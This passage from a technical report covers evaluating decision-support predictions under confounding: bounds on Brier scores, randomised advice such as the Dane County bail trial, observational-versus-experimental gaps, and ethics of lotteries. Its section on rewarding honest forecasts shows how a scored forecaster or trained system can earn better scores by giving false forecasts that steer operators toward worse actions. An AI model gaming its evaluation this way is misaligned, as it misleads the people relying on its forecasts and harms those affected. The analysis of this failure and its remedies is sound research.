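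Of two constant predictions, the lower one has the better Brier score whenever the failure rate is below their midpoint. In the triage log, the failure rate can't exceed 47.4% even with no assumptions, so a prediction of 50% beats one of 60% (midpoint 55%). That bound is not enough to rank predictions of 30% and 17.8%, because their midpoint is 23.9%. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the failure rate is at most 21.0%, so the 17.8% prediction is better. Its Brier score is between 0.133 and 0.167, while the score for 30% is between 0.153 and 0.174. These ranges overlap, but both scores depend on the same unknown failure rate, and the difference between them is always between 0.007 and 0.020.

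This ranking holds until $\Lambda$ reaches 1.95. The real confounding is stronger than that, and the 30% prediction is in fact better. Bounding the difference gives a more precise answer, but that answer can still be wrong if the assumed limit on confounding is too low.

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation to compare decision policies. If an existing policy and a proposed one would both turn a person away, that person's missing outcome often affects both scores equally. Bounding the difference directly gave narrower ranges for accuracy, true and false positive rates, and negative predictive value, which is the share of people turned away who didn't need help. It did not narrow the range for positive predictive value, which is calculated only from the people a policy selects. Outcomes are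 known for everyone the existing policy selected, so the two policies' scores have no missing outcomes in common.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a programme of extra care, asking whether an algorithm alone would do better than doctors who could see its risk score. When they bounded each policy separately, they could not tell which had the higher negative predictive value, except among patients aged 65 and over. When they bounded the difference directly, the algorithm alone did worse overall and in every subgroup except White patients under 65. The records were a synthetic version of the original data, so the result shows what the method can do but doesn't evaluate the programme. In small simulated samples, the wider ranges from bounding each policy separately contained the true difference more often, because their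 extra width covered some of the estimation error.

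## Randomising actions or advice

An organisation can replace some of the assumptions behind its bounds with data if it lets chance make a few decisions. Suppose a lottery picks 5% of the incoming triage cases, and the software closes those cases whatever the operators think. The draw has no connection with severity or with anything else about a case, so the 50 closed cases are a fair sample of all 1,000. Their failure rate needs no weights and no assumption about confounding. On average 15 of them fail, which is the correct 30%, with a standard error of

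$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} = 0.065.$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 17% to 43%, which barely includes the misleading 17.8% from the log without severity. With 10,000 incoming cases and 500 randomly assigned closures, the interval is 26% to 34%.

Comparing systems takes more data. The Brier scores of systems A and B under the target policy differ by only 0.012. That difference would just reach statistical significance with about 1,260 randomly assigned closures. If 5% of cases were closed at random, the organisation would need about 25,000 cases.

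Operators would have sent 18 of the 50 cases to review, and about nine of those 18 fail once the software closes them. The organisation can get a more precise estimate for the same harm if operators decide first and the lottery then overturns 5% of their overrides. That again closes 18 cases against the operators' judgement, but the estimate can also use the 640 cases that operators closed themselves, so the standard error falls from 6.5 percentage points to 4.4. This design only works if operators decide as they would without the lottery.

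When episodes are long, the lottery should select whole episodes, and the operator then follows every recommendation in the selected ones. All of the selected episodes count in full, whereas only 349 of 1,000 did in the earlier example with ten decisions.

A small lottery also tests the weights. With 4,000 incoming cases, the 12-point gap between the lottery's 30% and the log's 17.8% would be well over three standard errors, so the organisation would learn that its log lacks a confounder. If the two estimates agreed, the organisation would have some reason to use the estimate from the whole log, which is far more precise.

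### Showing the advice at random

Sometimes a human has to make the decision, for legal or other reasons. The organisation can then randomise whether the operator sees the advice. Suppose operators who don't see it close 10% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones:

| Per 1,000 cases | Advice shown | Advice hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases closed | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Mild cases closed | 540 | 420 | 120 |
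| All cases closed | 640 | 460 | 180 |
| Failures among closed cases | 114 | 66 | 48 |

The advice leads operators to close 180 more cases, and 48 more closed cases fail. Dividing 48 by 180 gives a failure rate of 26.7% for the cases that operators close only because of the advice. The evaluator doesn't need to know which cases these are or how severe they are.

The randomised display is an instrument. Let $Z$ be 1 if the operator sees the advice and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be the recommended action. Then

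$$\mathrm{E}[Y^a \mid \text{advice changes the decision}] = \frac{\mathrm{E}[Y\,\mathbf{1}(A=a) \mid Z=1]-\mathrm{E}[Y\,\mathbf{1}(A=a) \mid Z=0]}{P(A=a \mid Z=1)-P(A=a \mid Z=0)}.$$

Randomising the advice makes the two groups alike, so cases that operators would close either way contribute equally to both and cancel. Cases that they would review either way contribute nothing, which leaves only the cases in which the advice changes the decision. Replacing $Y$ with the squared error $(Y-p)^2$ gives the Brier score for those cases, which is 0.14 for the perfect predictions.

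The formula assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, and that it never pushes an operator away from the recommended action. Randomisation doesn't guarantee either assumption.

Even then, the experiment gives no outcomes for the 360 cases that operators send to review despite the advice, so the earlier bounds of 11.4% and 47.4% for "close every case" don't get tighter. Randomising advice is therefore good for deciding whether to show it, but provides much less evidence about letting the system act alone.

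### The judge in Dane County

The trial in Dane County used this design. A court clerk gave each case a number in sequence, and the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment only if the last digit was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't manipulate the assignment. They analysed 1,891 first hearings.

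The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or criminal history. The researchers did not have this information, so an ordinary weighted analysis of the judge's decisions could have been confounded. Randomising whether the judge saw the assessment removes this problem when estimating the effect of showing it.

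The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues publish show how often the judge released defendants without a deposit:

| Recommendation | Released, advice hidden | Released, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |

The overall release rate hardly changed because the advice raised it for some defendants and lowered it for others. The formula above therefore has to be applied separately to each recommendation. For defendants whom the assessment recommended releasing, the advice raised the release rate by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. It changed the decision for perhaps 21 of the 613 defendants, which is far too few to score predictions on.

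The instrument was stronger in the Utah trial. According to Imai and colleagues, 52.7% of all cases had a recommendation to release but ended in cash bail when the judge didn't see the advice, compared with 46.1% when the judge did. But weak instruments may be common in courts. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

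Ben-Michael and colleagues show that we can still answer one question exactly with this design, namely whether the advice makes the judge's decisions more accurate. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have committed none if released. We can't count the second kind from the log. But randomisation makes the share of defendants who would commit no crime if released the same in both groups. So if the judge releases more of these defendants in one group, the judge makes exactly that many fewer errors of the second kind there.

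Using the counts for new criminal activity in the 2020 paper, the two error rates change as follows when the judge sees the advice:

- Releases followed by a new crime fall from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%.
- Releases without a new crime rise from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail falls by 0.7 points.

The total error rate therefore falls by 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.7. Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant improvement. Only the difference between the two groups' total error rates is identified, not the rate in either group.

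The assessment never made decisions alone in the trial, so the data can only bound the accuracy of always following its recommendation. Among defendants recommended for release whose judge saw the advice, 70 of 613 got cash bail, so the rate of new crimes if the judge had released all 613 is uncertain by 11.4 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues still concluded that the assessment alone would make significantly more errors than the judge when predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by recommending unnecessary cash bail. They also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would give worse decisions.

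All of this assumes that defendants behave the same whether or not the judge saw the advice. This assumption could fail if a judge tells a defendant about a high score. Judges might also learn from the advice they see and apply the lesson to cases where it is hidden, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's responsiveness to advice depends on how researchers design the experiment.

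### Randomising whole sites

An organisation with many offices can randomly assign some of them to follow every recommendation and let the rest carry on as usual. This avoids carry-over between cases handled by the same person. It also shows what happens when every case in an office gets the same treatment, including whether reviewers or incident responders become overloaded. A lottery that closes 5% of cases can't show this, because it barely changes anyone's workload.

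Precision then depends mainly on the number of sites. Suppose ten offices close every case, and the offices' underlying failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 50 cases per office, the standard error of the average failure rate is 3.3 points, compared with 2.0 for 500 cases drawn individually. With 5,000 cases per office it is still 2.5 points, and more cases per office would not reduce it below that. The organisation would need to include more offices or switch each office between the two policies, as the vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho does with hospitals.

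Changing a whole site also tends to change several things at once. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* studied reforms that introduced the same assessment. Most changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the assessment report, so the report could have had only a small effect on judges. Randomising the sites would have given a sound estimate of the whole reform's effect, but not of the report's effect alone.

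### How far log-based estimates miss

Experiments also show how wrong an analysis of the log would have been. The largest comparison comes from Facebook, where advertisers can withhold a campaign from a random control group. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) re-analysed 663 such experiments without using the control groups. They compared users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't, and adjusted for differences between them using deep learning and more than 5,000 features of each user. They measured lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the rate of some action above what it would have been without the ad.

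| Action | Median lift, experiment | Doubly robust machine learning | Matching on the propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical error for a single campaign was larger than these medians indicate. With the doubly robust method, the median gap between estimated and experimental lift was 115 percentage points for early actions, 103 for middle ones and 57 for late ones.

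Lift exaggerates small differences when few people act, so these figures don't translate directly into errors in a prediction score. They can be roughly converted, because the rate without the ad equals the observed rate divided by one plus the lift. At the medians for the doubly robust method, a system that correctly predicted how many of the exposed users would act without the ad would get an OE ratio of $1.29/1.83 = 0.70$ for early actions, 0.75 for middle ones and 0.85 for late ones. These ratios are less extreme than the lifts, but an evaluator would still wrongly conclude that the system overestimates.

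Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. An automated auction chooses which ad a user sees, and the platform doesn't usually keep the details of each auction for later analysis, so the auction is in effect a learned agent with unlogged inputs. Adjustment still helped. In about four fifths of cases, the doubly robust method came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison did.

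Results in medicine are better. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs, each consisting of a trial and an attempt to imitate it with observational data. On average the imitations showed no clear bias, with effect estimates 0.97 times those of the trials, but only 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's result. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the imitation matched the trial's design most closely.

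The RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance claims to imitate 32 trials. The correlation between its results and the trials' results was 0.82, and 0.93 for the 16 closest imitations. But the project chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce. *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* explains that the data had to contain the main outcome, the treatments and the criteria for taking part.

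There are other reasons to treat the medical results as optimistic for deployment logs. Every imitation in the review came after the trial's result was published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out selective publication. They cite an earlier review, which found that studies published before the matching trials markedly overestimated mortality benefits. Most imitations also compared a drug with the same alternative the trial used, or a similar one. A doctor may have little private reason to prefer one of two similar drugs, but an operator who overrides advice often has a specific reason.

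These comparisons concern the effects of treatments and ads, so an organisation that wants to know the error in its own prediction scores still has to randomise its own actions or advice.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

So far this report has treated the predictions as fixed, but scoring can change them if a vendor's payment depends on the score or developers train the system to improve it. If the predictions also influence which action the operator takes, an ordinary accuracy score can reward false predictions.

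Suppose an alert concerns a busy server. The probability of a failure is 40% if the operator closes the alert and 90% if the operator takes the server offline. The operator always takes the action with the lower predicted risk, and the forecaster receives a Brier score only for its prediction about that action.

| Forecast for closing / going offline | Action taken | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
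| Honest: 40% / 90% | Close | 0.24 |
| False: 95% / 90% | Go offline | 0.09 |

The false forecast gets a better score because the outcome of going offline is easier to predict. The false forecast also leads the operator to choose an action that fails 90% of the time. No one could detect the lie from the log, because the operator never closes such alerts and the other forecast is perfectly calibrated.

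Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give a similar example for decision markets. In these markets, experts bet on the outcome of each possible action, and only the bets on the chosen action count. A company will invest in solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they made no change to the wind forecast. If the expert also says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

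Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every action some chance. Let $\phi(a)$ be the probability that the operator takes action $a$, which may depend on the forecasts, and let $S(p_a, Y^a)$ be the ordinary score of the forecast $p_a$. The forecaster receives the score for the action taken, divided by that action's probability. The expected reward is

$$\sum_a \phi(a)\,\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{S(p_a, Y^a)}{\phi(a)}\right] = \sum_a \mathrm{E}\big[S(p_a, Y^a)\big].$$

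The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the operator. The expected score is the sum of the scores the forecasts would get if the operator could test every action. With the Brier score, each term is best when the forecast is honest. In the server example, suppose the operator takes the better-looking action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The honest forecasts then have an expected penalty of $0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33$, compared with 0.63 for the false ones.

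The division is the same inverse probability weighting that corrects a deployment log, and it needs the same conditions. A system rewarded with scores estimated from the triage log without severity would learn to understate the risk, because a prediction of 17.8% would get a better score than the correct 30%.

The decision maker has to choose actions with some randomness for experts to have a reason to forecast every action honestly. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example of two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take. Both experts expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

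The probability can be very small, but rare actions then carry very large rewards or penalties. The score for an action with probability 1% is multiplied by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this leads to high variance and large worst-case losses for whoever pays the experts.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask what is possible without randomising. If the operator always takes the recommended action, they show, the forecaster can have a strict incentive to report only which action is best and how much benefit to expect from it. Their solution is to give or sell the forecaster a share in the operator's success. For a yes-or-no outcome, one such rule pays 1 for a good outcome and then subtracts the squared error. If the recommended action succeeds with probability $\mu$ and the forecaster reports $m$, the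 expected reward is

$$\mu - \big[(m-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)\big] = \mu^2 - (m-\mu)^2.$$

An honest forecast removes the second term, and recommending the action with the highest chance of success maximises the first. In the server example, recommending closure scores 0.36 and recommending going offline scores 0.01. But the score does not reward an accurate forecast for the rejected action, which is the counterfactual prediction the evaluator wanted to test.

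Competition between forecasters may help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, and the operator believes the most favourable forecast for each action, the operator chooses the best action in equilibrium without randomising. Collusion could undermine this. None of these rules is enough if the forecaster has its own stake in the decision, such as a vendor that sells one of the options. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for this situation.

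### When a lottery is acceptable

In the triage example, a 5% lottery would cause about nine extra failures per 1,000 cases, whereas full automation would cause 186. An organisation that seriously intends to automate should therefore prefer the lottery, but one with no such plan would be causing nine failures just to find out what automation would do. The people harmed may also be outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as customers whose data an attacker steals.

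Limiting the lottery to mild cases makes it easier to defend but less useful. The number of failures it causes falls from about nine to 0.3, but it provides no evidence about severe cases, which account for 240 of the 300 failures under full automation. A sensible compromise is to start with mild cases, add severe ones in small numbers under close monitoring, and stop at a number of failures agreed in advance. If the people monitoring the closed cases intervene to prevent failures, however, the experiment will measure a different policy.

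Few people would accept a court that released defendants at random. The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge received the assessment and left every decision to the judge, and Harvard's ethics board approved it. Withholding advice can also be hard to justify once an organisation believes the advice helps. After two and a half years, the county ended the randomisation and began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody, so new cases no longer added to the comparison (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

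Experiments can also be too slow for systems that change often. The Dane County trial began in the middle of 2017, and Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised its final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* more than six years later. That delay is acceptable for a fixed risk formula, but not for an AI system that its vendor updates every month. For such a system, a small permanent lottery is more practical than a single large trial, because it produces randomised outcomes for each new version as soon as operators begin to use it.
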